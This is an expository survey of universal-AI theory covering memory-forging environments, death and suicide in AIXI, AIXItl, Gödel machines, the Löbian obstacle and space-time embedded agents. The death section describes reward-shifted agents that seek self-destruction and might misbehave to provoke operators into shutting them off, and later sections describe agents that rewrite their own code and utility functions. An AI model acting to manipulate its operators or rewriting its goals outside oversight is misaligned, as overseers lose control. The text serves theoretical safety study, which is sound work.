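Orseau and Ring argue, without full proofs, that some agents are predictable enough for an environment to keep altering their memory. An agent that seeks correct predictions settles into computable behaviour both in a world that shows only 0s and in one that shows only 1s. After enough steps, an environment can keep switching the agent's memory between these two pasts forever. A reward maximiser is vulnerable too, because it stops exploring in some environments. Encrypting the memory doesn't help in general, since the agent can write to its memory only if the environment provides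 a way.

The knowledge-seeking agent seems safer. If a program could always predict the agent's next action, the agent could never distinguish two worlds that differ only in what follows the actions it doesn't take. This would contradict an earlier proof that the agent learns to tell such worlds apart. Orseau and Ring conclude that an environment can deceive it only a finite number of times. They admit that their argument doesn't rule out an environment that constructs a consistent forgery by transforming the existing history instead of predicting actions.

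### Why random behaviour can help

A deterministic agent without a clock repeats its action whenever the environment restores the same memory. Orseau and Ring use this to construct an environment in which every such agent fails. For the first two steps, the environment gives a reward of 0 and sets the agent's memory to a fixed value $o_0$. From the third step on, it gives a reward of 0 and restores $o_0$ if the agent repeats its action from step two, and otherwise gives a reward of 1 and sets the memory to $o_1$.

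A deterministic agent never earns anything here. An agent that picks uniformly among $n$ actions earns $1-1/n$ per step on average, which is 0.5 for two actions and 0.9 for ten. (The paper prints $1/n$, which agrees with its own rule only for two actions.)

A little randomness is enough for the agent to eventually receive a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose that with memory $o_0$ the agent takes $b$ 99 per cent of the time and $a$ otherwise, and that with memory $o_1$ it always takes $a$. It most likely takes $b$ at step two, but it eventually takes $a$, which gives it a reward of 1 and the memory $o_1$. From then on it receives a reward of 1 at every step, so its long-run average reward is above 0.99.

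In the standard framework, no random policy beats the best deterministic one, because the history contains everything the agent has seen and done. Here, randomness makes up for missing information. A deterministic agent with a clock could earn the full reward by taking $a$ at step two and $b$ at every later step. Randomising also weakens the agent's test for forged memories, because a recorded action proves a forgery only if the agent would never have taken it.

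### How far to trust the present memory

An agent that knows its memory may be false has to ask which environments could have produced it. It doesn't know how many steps have passed, so Orseau and Ring add up the possibilities over all steps. For deterministic environments $q$ that ignore the agent's actions, they define

$$\overset{*}{\rho}(m)=\sum_q w_q\sum_{t\,:\,q\text{ gives }m\text{ at }t}\frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma},$$

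where $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$ and $\Gamma$ is the sum of these weights. This is the probability of having memory $m$ at an unknown time, not the probability that $m$ is true. To estimate the latter, an agent could calculate how much of the total comes from environments that keep an honest record.

Suppose the memory consists of ten 1s. An honest environment adds a 1 at every step, so it produces this memory only at step ten. A static environment installs the same ten 1s at every step. If its program needs four extra bits to specify the number ten, it has a sixteenth of the honest environment's prior weight. With $\gamma=0.9$, step ten has 0.039 of the total weight across time steps. If these are the only candidates, the memory is true with probability $0.039/(0.039+0.0625)=0.38$. For a memory of fifty 1s, with six extra bits in the static program, the probability falls to 0.035.

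The agent trusts the longer memory less mainly because discounting makes late steps improbable. Infinitely many steps cannot all have equal positive weight, so some such discounting is unavoidable. Orseau and Ring suggest $\gamma_t=2^{-K(t)}$ as the closest to equal weights. With this choice, the honest and static environments receive about equal weight.

If the environment responds to actions, the probability of each memory depends on the agent's policy, and the best policy depends on those probabilities. Orseau and Ring avoid this circularity by averaging over all action sequences of each length, as if the agent had acted at random. This ignores what the agent knows about its own policy, including the test for forged actions. They suspect there may be no canonical way to assign probabilities to memories. They also leave open what happens if the environment can rewrite the agent's code,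 in which case the agent can't use its present policy to check its past actions.

### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* defines the agent's chance of dying after history $h$ and action $a$ as the probability missing from the semimeasure $\mu$:

$$L_\mu(ha)=1-\sum_e\mu(e\mid ha).$$

If no percept comes, there is no new history for the policy to act on, so the interaction ends.

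One could also model death as a state that the agent can never leave, in which it receives the same percept $e^d$ with reward 0 forever. For a reward maximiser, the two models are equivalent. Given any environment $\mu$, build $\mu'$ by giving $e^d$ the missing probability $L_\mu(ha)$ and leaving the probabilities of all other percepts unchanged. Once $e^d$ has appeared, it repeats with certainty. Every policy then has the same value in $\mu$ and $\mu'$, as *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves by splitting the expected reward at each step into two parts:

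1. Histories without $e^d$ have the same probability in both environments, so they contribute the same amount.
2. Histories that have reached $e^d$ exist only in $\mu'$, and they contribute nothing because their reward is 0.

For example, suppose each step has a 0.1 chance of death and otherwise gives a reward of 0.5. With $\gamma=0.9$, the value satisfies $V=0.9\,(0.5+0.9V)$, so $V\approx2.4$, compared with 5 if there were no risk. Adding a term for the death state, $0.1\,(0+0.9\cdot0)$, does not change the value.

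### Why shifting the rewards matters

In an environment without death, adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises the value of every policy by $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the best policy stays the same. If the environment can end, the agent receives the constant only while it is alive:

$$V^\pi_{r+c}=V^\pi_r+c\,N^\pi,$$

where $N^\pi$ is the expected number of steps the agent survives under $\pi$, with later steps discounted as usual. A positive $c$ therefore favours policies that keep the agent alive longer, and a negative $c$ favours policies that end its life sooner.

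Certain and immediate death is worth 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every other action is worth at least 0, and the agent avoids death as long as some action is worth more than 0. If all rewards are negative, every action that might let the agent survive is worth less than 0, so it chooses certain death if it can. For example, an agent that can earn 0.5 per step values living at 5 when $\gamma=0.9$. After subtracting 1 from every reward, it values living at −5 and prefers to die. If rewards lie between −1 and 0 and the agent can earn 0 forever, it is indifferent, so the theorem about death-seeking requires strictly negative rewards. Both theorems assume the agent knows its environment. Unlike the survival agent, this agent has no explicit survival goal, and its attitude to death depends only on where zero lies on the reward scale.

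The constant also matters when death is only a risk. In an example by Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a one-in-two chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. Always playing safe has value 1, and always taking the risk has value $\sum_t 2\cdot2^{-t}\cdot2^{-t}=2/3$. Subtracting 0.9 from both rewards leaves them positive but changes these values to 0.1 and 0.37, so the agent takes the risk.

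*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* tentatively suggests using negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent that preferred to die would destroy itself once it was competent enough, without its designers having to specify a trigger condition. But the agent would be dangerous in the meantime, and designing a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself would be difficult. It could also misbehave to make its operators switch it off, like the agent in Soares and colleagues' model when the utility of shutting down is too high.

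### Growing confidence in survival

An agent that doesn't know how dangerous its environment is becomes more confident as it survives. Let $\mu$ be a risky environment and $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ its safe counterpart, in which the agent never dies and the percepts keep their relative probabilities. After every percept $e$, Bayes' rule multiplies the ratio of their weights by

$$\frac{\mu(e\mid ha)}{\mu_{\text{norm}}(e\mid ha)}=1-L_\mu(ha).$$

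This factor is never above 1, and it is below 1 whenever the agent has survived a real risk. The weight of the risky environment therefore never rises relative to that of the safe one.

Suppose the agent starts with equal credence in a safe world and in one that kills it with probability 0.1 per step. After it survives $n$ steps, its credence in the safe world is $1/(1+0.9^n)$.

| Steps survived | Credence in the safe world | Chance of death at the next step |
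|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.011 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.0005 |

AIXI's estimate of its chance of death on the path it follows also provably goes to zero, even if the true environment is risky. This limit has little practical meaning if the risk is constant, because the agent almost certainly dies eventually. At a 10 per cent risk per step, only about 35 per cent of agents survive ten steps, and 0.5 per cent survive fifty.

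Suppose an AIXI agent can either take an action that is always safe or jump off a cliff. If its rewards are non-negative and it gives enough weight to the possibility that the fall is fatal, it never jumps, so it never gets evidence about whether jumping is fatal. It can become certain that it will live forever on its present path while still believing that it could die by jumping. To become convinced that it is immortal, it would have to jump and survive.

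### Whether the confidence is justified

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* attributes the agent's growing confidence that it is in the safe environment to an observation selection effect. Only the agent's death could favour the risky environment over its safe counterpart, and the agent can't learn from its own death. The inference may therefore seem fixed in advance, since every living agent moves towards the same conclusion.

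A surviving agent's growing confidence that its world is safe is justified if its prior is sound. If 1,000 agents start in safe worlds and 1,000 in worlds with a 10 per cent risk of death per step, all of the first group and about 349 of the second are still running after ten steps. About 74 per cent of the survivors are in safe worlds, which matches the credence of each survivor that started with an even prior. Survivors' confidence always rises because the agents whose deaths would have revealed the danger can no longer update.

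Survivors in the dangerous worlds are still overconfident, which can affect their decisions. Suppose crossing a road one last time is worth 0.2 to an agent but risks a future worth 5. At the initial chance of death, 0.05, the expected loss is 0.25, so the agent stays where it is. After ten survived crossings, the estimated chance is 0.026 and the expected loss is 0.13, so it crosses. In the dangerous world, the true expected loss is 0.5. Designers who look only at agents that are still running would see the same biased sample, but unlike the agents, they can also count the failures.

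Past survival is evidence of safety only if the agent can trust its memory. An environment that can add ten safe crossings to the agent's history can make the agent confident that crossing is safe without ever exposing it to danger.

### Other readings of the missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* takes the equivalence between the missing probability and a death state as a sign that both definitions capture something fundamental. The equivalence is weak evidence that reading the missing probability as death is more than a convention, because the proof sets the reward in the death state to 0 to make the values match. A better argument is that semimeasures can represent any sequence of death probabilities, so they are a natural tool for a modeller who already knows that an environment can end.

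In AIXI's mixture, however, the missing probability comes from programs that stop printing percepts, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong arguments that this tends to coincide with a real chance of death. They discuss treating the missing probability instead as a defect of the predictors, which could be fixed by rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. It can also be treated as total ignorance about what comes next. The agent then considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations, and a cautious agent assumes the worst one.

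Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI, as originally defined, counts only rewards in histories that never end. It therefore prefers a reward of 0.01 followed by an endless series of zeros to a reward of 1 followed by the end of the environment. They recommend the recursive value function, which counts every reward received, because it makes near-optimal behaviour easier to compute. They decline to debate whether real environments can end.

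In Wyeth and Hutter's example with the risky action, the choice of reading determines what the agent does:

| Reading of the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 0.67 | safe |
| Only endless histories count | 1 | 0 | safe |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst continuation | 1 | 1.33 | risky |
| Defect, removed by rescaling | 1 | 2 | risky |

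The ignorant but cautious agent takes the risk because the lowest reward in this environment is 1, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 per step, and the cautious reading agrees with the death reading. Adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the cautious agent's preferences, because the value of the worst continuation shifts with them. The switch from avoiding death to seeking it therefore comes from fixing the value of missing percepts at 0. Wyeth and Hutter also find that the cautious value can be easier to approximate, but they don't think ignorance by itself justifies assuming the worst.

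For AIXI, the death interpretation is a convention, but it has large consequences. Designers who adopt it can use Wyeth and Hutter's general utility functions, which assign values to histories that end as well as to those that go on forever. This lets designers set the value of death explicitly instead of relying on the zero point of the reward scale.

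## Limited computation and self-improvement by proof

The agents discussed so far gain nothing from faster code, because in the standard framework the environment does not change until the agent has chosen its action. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, use this point to distinguish adaptation from self-improvement. An agent adapts by finding a better action for the same situation. It improves itself by finding the same action sooner, which matters only if the environment keeps changing while the agent computes.

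In their own framework, the agent and the environment both advance by one state per cycle, and the agent's last output stays in force until it produces another. Suppose a task lasts ten cycles and gives a reward of 1 for each cycle in which the right output is in force. A program that needs eight cycles to find this output earns a total of 2, and one that needs two cycles earns 8. A third program, which produces an output worth 0.7 per cycle after one cycle and keeps it, earns 6.3. In the standard framework, the first two programs would be equally good and the third would be the worst.

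Encryption is an extreme example of how AIXI's definition ignores computation time. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that AIXI would find it easy to decrypt a message if it had the public key, because a very short program can recover the message by searching for the key's prime factors, even though this program would run for longer than anyone could wait.

### AIXItl

One way to limit AIXI's computation is to restrict its mixture to environments whose programs have at most $\tilde l$ bits and run for at most $\tilde t$ steps, leaving its planning method unchanged. The agent then does at least as well as any brute-force planner that uses a single environment of this kind, but takes about $2^{\tilde l}$ times as long. This guarantee is weak because, for example, a chess program that examines every line of play by brute force plays very poorly in a reasonable amount of time.

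Hutter's AIXItl therefore searches over agents instead of environments. At each step $k$, every candidate program $p$ outputs an action and a number $w_k$, its estimate of the reward it can expect from then on. AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. Without further conditions, the program that exaggerated most would always win, so AIXItl admits a program only with a proof that, for every history $h$,

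$$w_k\le V^{p}_{\xi}(h).$$

A program that satisfies this condition never overstates its value under the universal mixture. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Before the first action, AIXItl writes out every string of $l_P$ bits and keeps those that are valid proofs of this condition for some program.
2. It discards programs longer than $\tilde l$ bits. If a remaining program ever takes more than $\tilde t$ steps to answer, AIXItl stops it and sets its estimate for that step to 0.
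3. At every later step, it runs all the remaining programs on the history, takes the action of the one with the highest estimate, and observes the next percept.

Programs with such proofs exist. An algorithm can approximate the optimal value under $\xi$ from below, so a program can run this approximation for a fixed time and report the value reached. With a long enough running time, the estimate is as close to the optimum as desired.

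AIXItl selects the program with the highest proven lower bound on its reward. Suppose one program would earn 6 and has a proven bound of 5, while another would earn 8 but has a proven bound of only 2. AIXItl follows the first, and it does not consider a third program that estimates 10 without a proof.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* proves that, after every history, AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any program within the three limits. The theorem compares estimates, not actual rewards, so it does not cover good programs that cannot justify their actions or whose proofs are too long. Switching between programs can also cause difficulty, because one program may steer a chess game into a position that only it can play well, and its replacement then has to continue the first program's strategy.

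The computation required is prohibitive. Checking the candidate proofs takes on the order of $l_P^2\cdot2^{l_P}$ steps, and each later action takes on the order of $2^{\tilde l}\cdot\tilde t$. If $\tilde l$ is 100 bits, or about twelve characters, and $\tilde t$ is 1,000 steps, one action requires about $10^{33}$ steps, which would take about 40 million years on a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second.

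*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* predicts that AIXItl will converge to AIXI "in some sense" as the limits grow. But AIXItl cannot always settle on AIXI's exact action, because a sequence of ever larger AIXItl agents would then compute AIXI in the limit, which Leike proved impossible.

### The Gödel machine

AIXItl's search for proofs is hardwired, so the agent can never make it cheaper. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite all of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs. It works as follows:

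1. **Initial code.** The designers install a problem solver, which interacts with the environment, and a proof searcher, which runs alongside it. The problem solver can be any existing learning algorithm, or even AIXItl.
2. **Axioms.** The software contains axioms about the hardware, the cost of each instruction, the rewards, the environment, and the rules of arithmetic and probability. Another axiom states the utility function, typically the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life. The axioms also describe the initial software itself. This is not circular, because a program can print its own source code.
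3. **Search.** The searcher runs small programs called proof techniques. These can add a line to a proof only by stating an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording what is currently in the machine's memory, so every line is valid. A proof technique can also propose new code, called a *switchprog*.
4. **Target theorem.** The searcher looks for a proof that, at some time $t_1$ in the near future,
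$$u(\text{run the switchprog at }t_1)>u(\text{keep the present code at }t_1).$$
5. **Switch.** If the machine finds a proof before $t_1$, it waits until then and hands control to the switchprog, which may overwrite the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms and the utility function.

The searcher works in rounds. In round $i$, it gives a proof technique with initial probability $P$ $2^iP$ steps if $P$ is at least $2^{-i}$. A technique that has probability $2^{-10}$ and needs 1,000 steps finishes in round 20, after the searcher has spent at most about two million steps in total. The slowdown depends on the technique's initial probability, not on the difficulty of the problem.

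A Gödel machine can change its utility function only if it proves that the change is an improvement under its current function. It would not set its utility to the constant 1, as the chess agent can, because the target theorem uses the current function to compare the futures with and without the change. In this respect, the machine is a realistic agent that acts on proofs.

### In what sense a rewrite is optimal

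The Gödel machine installs the first rewrite it can prove useful. According to Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem, this choice is not greedy, because the alternative of keeping the present code includes continuing to search for other rewrites. A proof of the target theorem therefore establishes that switching now is better than waiting for anything the searcher would find later.

Suppose the machine has 900 steps left and earns 0.5 per step. It has found a rewrite that would raise this rate to 0.6, and after 200 more steps of searching it would find one that raises the rate to 0.9. Installing a rewrite takes 10 steps, during which the machine neither earns nor searches.

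| Choice | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Keep the present code and wait for the second rewrite | 721 |
| Install the first rewrite, which deletes the searcher | 534 |
| Install the first rewrite, which keeps the searcher | 732 |

The machine should install the first rewrite only if it preserves the searcher. But the machine has to prove this without knowing what the searcher will find, which may be very hard. Schmidhuber replies that the machine only has to prove which value is higher, not calculate either. He argues, for example, that it may be easy to prove the benefit of making a subroutine twice as fast.

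The theorem holds only relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial proof searcher. A much better rewrite may exist that this searcher would never find. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If they describe the memory as free of errors, the machine may prove that a rewrite is beneficial even though a single flipped bit would ruin it. Schmidhuber considers a probabilistic description of the hardware more realistic. With such a description, the machine can prove only that a statement holds with a certain probability.

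### What the proof requirement excludes

A Gödel machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms of this kind leaves some true statements unprovable, and environments can be constructed in which the machine never proves a target theorem. Some proofs exist but are too long for the machine's memory or lifetime. If the machine never finds a proof, it keeps its initial problem solver and has wasted the time it spent searching.

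Uncertainty alone does not rule out a rewrite. The patch that would raise the chess agent's earnings from 0.6 to 0.7 per step, but might ruin its play and reduce them to 0.1, is worth installing if the chance of ruin is below one in six. A Gödel machine can install it if the axioms, together with what the machine has observed, imply that the chance is that low. If they imply nothing about the risk, the machine must not install the patch, even if a thousand other machines have done so without trouble.

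Schmidhuber defends the proof requirement by arguing that people can't do much either if an improvement has no proof. People can't be certain of an improvement without a proof, but programmers routinely accept changes because they have worked in tests. His own earlier success-story algorithm also judged changes by their results. It let a learner modify itself, checked from time to time whether reward had accelerated since each modification, and undid the modifications that failed this check.

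Some useful proofs may be short. Schmidhuber imagines a machine whose problem solver is AIXItl and whose environment gives the maximum reward for repeatedly pressing a lever. With suitable axioms, the machine can quickly prove that it should interrupt AIXItl's enormous set-up phase and start pressing. It might then also delete the proof searcher, since there are no further improvements to find.

### Joining Legg's measure to bounded optimality

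The Gödel machine is a method for finding better programs under limits on time and memory. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring combine two earlier ideas to define which program would be best under such limits.

Shane Legg's measure of intelligence scores a policy by its expected total reward in a universal mixture of environments. AIXI has the highest score, but a computer that tried to follow its definition would compute forever without acting. Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, from 1995, compares only the programs that a given machine can run. The program gets a fixed amount of time at each interaction, such as 0.01 seconds, and the machine takes a default action if the program has not produced one by then. The best program is the one whose resulting behaviour has the highest average utility over a set of environments.

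Orseau and Ring combine Russell's limits with a universal belief $\rho$ and let the program replace itself. Let $\Pi^{\tilde t,\tilde l}$ be the set of policies that need at most $\tilde t$ steps per interaction and $\tilde l$ bits of memory, including their own code. The optimal agent is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde t,\tilde l}}V(\pi_1,\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the empty history and

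$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{a,\,\pi'}\pi_t(a,\pi'\mid e_{t-1})\sum_e\rho(e\mid ha)\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(hae)+V(\pi',hae)\bigr].$$

Here $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$, and $\pi'$ is the policy that the agent selects for the next step. The formula is the realistic value function, except that every policy must stay within the limits.

The policy $\pi_t$ receives only the last percept $e_{t-1}$, not the whole history, so the agent can remember something only by writing it into the code of its successor. The distinction between learning and self-modification, which was clear for agents with a complete external history, therefore disappears. To learn that action $a$ yields high reward, the agent must include this information in its next program, and it may have to delete something else to make room.

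No algorithm can compute the optimal agent in general, because the definition uses a universal belief. But the agent is an ordinary program that runs within the computational limits. AIXItl, by contrast, searches through all short programs at every step, so it exceeds the limits it places on them. Under the new definition, whoever chooses the first program has to do the search, and the definition does not explain how an agent could recognise a good successor.

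### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that accepts a successor only after proving it safe runs into a problem when the successor also relies on proofs. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. The agent cannot predict their individual actions, so it needs a general argument.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms $T$ that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that uses the same axioms and the same rule. The natural argument is that the successor will act only when $T$ proves the action safe, and that whatever $T$ proves is true. The second premise is the problem. Write $\Box_T\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Löb's theorem says that if $T$ proves $\Box_T\varphi\to\varphi$, then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. It follows from Gödel's second incompleteness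 theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose $T$ proves that if $\varphi$ is provable in $T$, then $\varphi$ is true.
2. Add the axiom "not $\varphi$" to $T$. The new system proves that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$.
3. If $T$ does not prove $\varphi$, then adding "not $\varphi$" to $T$ creates no contradiction. The new system has therefore proved its own consistency.
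4. By Gödel's theorem, the new system must be inconsistent, which means that $T$ proves $\varphi$.

Let $\varphi$ be the statement that dropping an anvil on the agent's computer is safe. If $T$ proved that every action it proves safe is in fact safe, it would also prove $\varphi$ and the safety of every other action. A useful agent therefore cannot justify a successor with equally strong axioms in this way. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust the successor the Löbian obstacle. An agent "tiles" if it can approve similar successors, which can then approve similar successors of their own.

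The obstacle does not affect a rewrite that provably makes the same choices as the old code, because the agent doesn't have to trust any future proof. But it affects rewrites of a Gödel machine's proof searcher. If the searcher becomes twice as fast, the machine will install later rewrites sooner, which is an advantage only if those rewrites are good. Schmidhuber says that any proof of a target theorem automatically covers all the later self-modifications that it affects. This is correct if the machine has such a proof, but Löb's theorem blocks the most obvious way of finding one.

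### Partial answers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in a 2013 paper on tiling agents. A stronger formal system can prove that a weaker one is sound, so one option is for each agent to approve successors that use a weaker system. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each $T_{k+1}$ add the principle that whatever $T_k$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_{100}$ can approve a successor that uses $T_{99}$, and so on. But each generation has weaker axioms than the last, and after 100 generations the agent uses $T_0$ and cannot approve any successor.

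Their other approach, parametric polymorphism, keeps the axioms the same. The system contains an unspecified whole number $\kappa$ and the principle

$$\Box_T\varphi(\kappa)\to\bigl(\kappa>0\to\varphi(\kappa-1)\bigr).$$

If the system proves something about $\kappa$, it can conclude that the same is true of $\kappa-1$. Let $\varphi(\kappa)$ be "no harm occurs in the next $\kappa$ steps". A successor acts only if it can prove this, so the agent can conclude that the successor will cause no harm for $\kappa-1$ steps. If the present step is also harmless, no harm occurs for $\kappa$ steps, which is what the agent had to prove. Since $\kappa$ can be any number, the argument covers any finite number of future steps, and each generation can use it again.

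This method suits goals that consist of avoiding something, but is less helpful when the agent has to bring something about. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study a model based on formal logic in which naive approaches fail. The agent either cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites or falls into what they call the procrastination paradox.

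For example, an agent has to press a button once, at any time. If it fully trusts its successor's proofs, it can reason that the successor will either press the button or prove that someone will press it later. The agent concludes that the button will be pressed anyway, so it doesn't press it. Every successor reasons the same way, and no one ever presses the button. With parametric polymorphism, the agent avoids this mistake because it cannot prove that $\kappa$ is greater than 0. But for the same reason, it can't leave the button to a reliable successor based only on that successor's proofs.

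Fallenstein also found a way to have an endless sequence of generations in which each trusts the next, which Soares later wrote up. The countdown starts from $k$, the position of the first contradiction in a list of all proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. There may be no such contradiction, in which case $k$ doesn't exist. Let $C_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let $C_{j+1}$ be arithmetic plus the statement that $C_j$ is consistent. In one version, generation $n$ uses arithmetic plus the axiom that if ZFC has a first contradiction at position $k$, then $C_{k-n}$ is consistent.

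Each generation can then prove that the next is consistent. If there is a contradiction at $k$, the next generation's axioms amount to $C_{k-n}$, which is consistent by the present generation's axiom. If there is none, ZFC is consistent, and so are the next generation's axioms, because ZFC proves all of them. If ZFC is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, the countdown never ends.

Consistency is weaker than truth, but it is enough for some safety claims. If harm occurred at some step in a computable world, a finite calculation would show it, so a consistent system that includes arithmetic could not prove that harm never occurs. But the construction is more of a trick than an explanation of why an agent should trust its own reasoning, because it relies on an unrelated question about set theory.

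### Replacing proof by tests

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes the Gödel machine as the theoretical ceiling of self-improvement. Recent systems named after it use tests instead of proofs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent built on a language model edits its own code, and the system tests each new version and keeps an archive from which later versions can branch. Over 80 rounds, its score on the full Polyglot programming benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. A fixed procedure produces the instructions that guide its self-modification. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure editable too, and reports a median rise from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent over five runs. Its system also improved from 0 to 71 per cent at predicting whether conferences had accepted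 research papers, though it started at 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format. The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which version to modify stayed fixed, and the paper does not claim to show self-accelerating improvement.

The Darwin Gödel Machine was also tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that Epoch AI rated as flawed in September 2026. OpenAI had audited the benchmark earlier that year and found tests that rejected correct solutions, and evidence that models had seen some of the problems in training. These findings do not concern Polyglot. Even a sound benchmark measures only how well a program solves problems now. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a higher-scoring program can have worse descendants than a lower-scoring one, so a system that always builds on its highest-scoring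 version may neglect versions with better descendants.

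## Agents computed by their environment

The resource-limited agent in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* can replace its own program, but the environment can neither read nor alter that program, and a machine outside the environment runs it. Orseau and Ring then remove these protections in two stages, first moving the agent's code and memory into the environment, and then letting the environment run the code as well.

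### Space embedding

A space-embedded agent keeps its program and memory in the environment, while an infinitely fast device outside still runs the program. The 2011 model with writable code gave the agent a protected record of its past, which it now loses. Let $\pi_t$ be everything stored in the agent's part of the world at step $t$. At each step, the device runs $\pi_t$ and outputs an ordinary action $a'_t$ together with a proposal $\pi'_{t+1}$ for what the memory should contain next. The environment returns an observation $o'_t$ and the actual next content $\pi_{t+1}$, which may be quite different from the proposal. The value is

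$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{a}\pi_t(a\mid o'_{t-1})\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(hao)+V(\pi_{t+1},hao)\bigr],$$

with $a=(a'_t,\pi'_{t+1})$ and $o=(o'_t,\pi_{t+1})$.

The separate action and observation are now redundant. A camera can write its picture directly into the agent's memory, and a motor can read its next command from there, as devices attached to real computers often do. The agent then only has to output a proposal, and the environment only has to return the actual content:

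$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{\pi'}\pi_t(\pi')\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid h')\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(h'\pi_{t+1})+V(\pi_{t+1},h')\bigr],\qquad h'=h\pi_t\pi'.$$

Here $h$ lists the actual and proposed contents at earlier steps. Suppose a robot proposes to keep a note that a door is locked, but a technician deletes the note and installs a faster search routine. The next policy contains the routine but not the note, and $\rho$ gives the probability of this change.

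According to Orseau and Ring, a space-embedded agent can in principle predict that people will update its code, whereas AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine cannot. Their claim about the Gödel machine seems too strong, because the machine's axioms can include a probabilistic description of how its memory might change.

### Why no agent is best in every environment

Once the environment contains the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent is asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments. Orseau and Ring state this in a single sentence, and the proof is short:

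1. Take any agent and let $\pi$ be its initial program. Construct an environment that compares the first program in the agent's memory with a stored copy of $\pi$ and remembers the result.
2. If the two programs match, the environment gives a reward of 0 at every step. Otherwise it gives a reward of 1 at every step.
3. The agent that started as $\pi$ earns 0 per step forever, and every other agent earns 1, so the gap never closes.
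4. Since $\pi$ can be any program, every agent has an environment in which it does worse than all the others.

Traps lead to a similar result for deterministic agents in the standard framework, but in that framework two agents that behave identically always earn the same reward. Here the reward does not depend on behaviour, and a single extra blank space in the code raises it from 0 to 1. The environment has to remember the first program, because if it looked only at the current one, the agent could escape the zero reward by adding the blank space itself.

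Despite this result, we can still rank agents by their average performance. An environment that singles out $\pi$ takes at least about as many bits to describe as $\pi$ does. If that is 1,000 bits, a universal prior gives the environment a weight of at most roughly $2^{-1000}$, so it hardly affects the average.

### Space-time embedding

A space-embedded agent still has unlimited computing power, because the device outside the environment runs programs instantly. Orseau and Ring therefore let the environment run the program too. In the last equation, this means replacing $\pi_t(\pi')$, the probability that the device outputs a proposal, with the probability that the environment produces it. The proposal and the actual next content are then both products of the environment, so a single step can cover both. What remains is

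$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr],\qquad \pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),$$

where $\pi_{1:t}$ is the sequence of contents up to step $t$, $\pi_{<t}$ is the same sequence without the last one, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of initial programs with at most $\tilde l$ bits.

Writing out the recursion gives

$$V(\pi_1)=\mathbb E_\rho\Bigl[\,\sum_{t\ge2}\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})\;\Big|\;\pi_1\Bigr].$$

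*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2014) uses nearly the same form, with a utility that depends only on the present content. The value of a program is the utility we expect if we put it into the world and let the world run. In the standard framework, an optimal agent maximises at every step, but here we maximise only over $\pi_1$.

The definition needs no time limit because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets, so slow programs already get lower values. In the earlier ten-cycle task, a program that needs eight cycles to find the right output earns only 2, and one that never finishes earns nothing. A program can also raise its value by improving the machine that runs it, for instance by cooling the processor.

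A limit on the initial length is still necessary, because without one there may be no best program. Suppose every additional 20 bits let a program store the right response to one more emergency. A longer program would then always be better, so no program of finite length would be optimal. With at most $\tilde l$ bits there are only $2^{\tilde l+1}-1$ programs, so at least one has the highest value. Orseau and Ring interpret $\tilde l$ as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. The limit applies only to the first step, and the program can later grow as much as the world allows.

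They suggest picturing the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine uses this tape like any other part of its working memory, and no special interface connects the tape to the rest.

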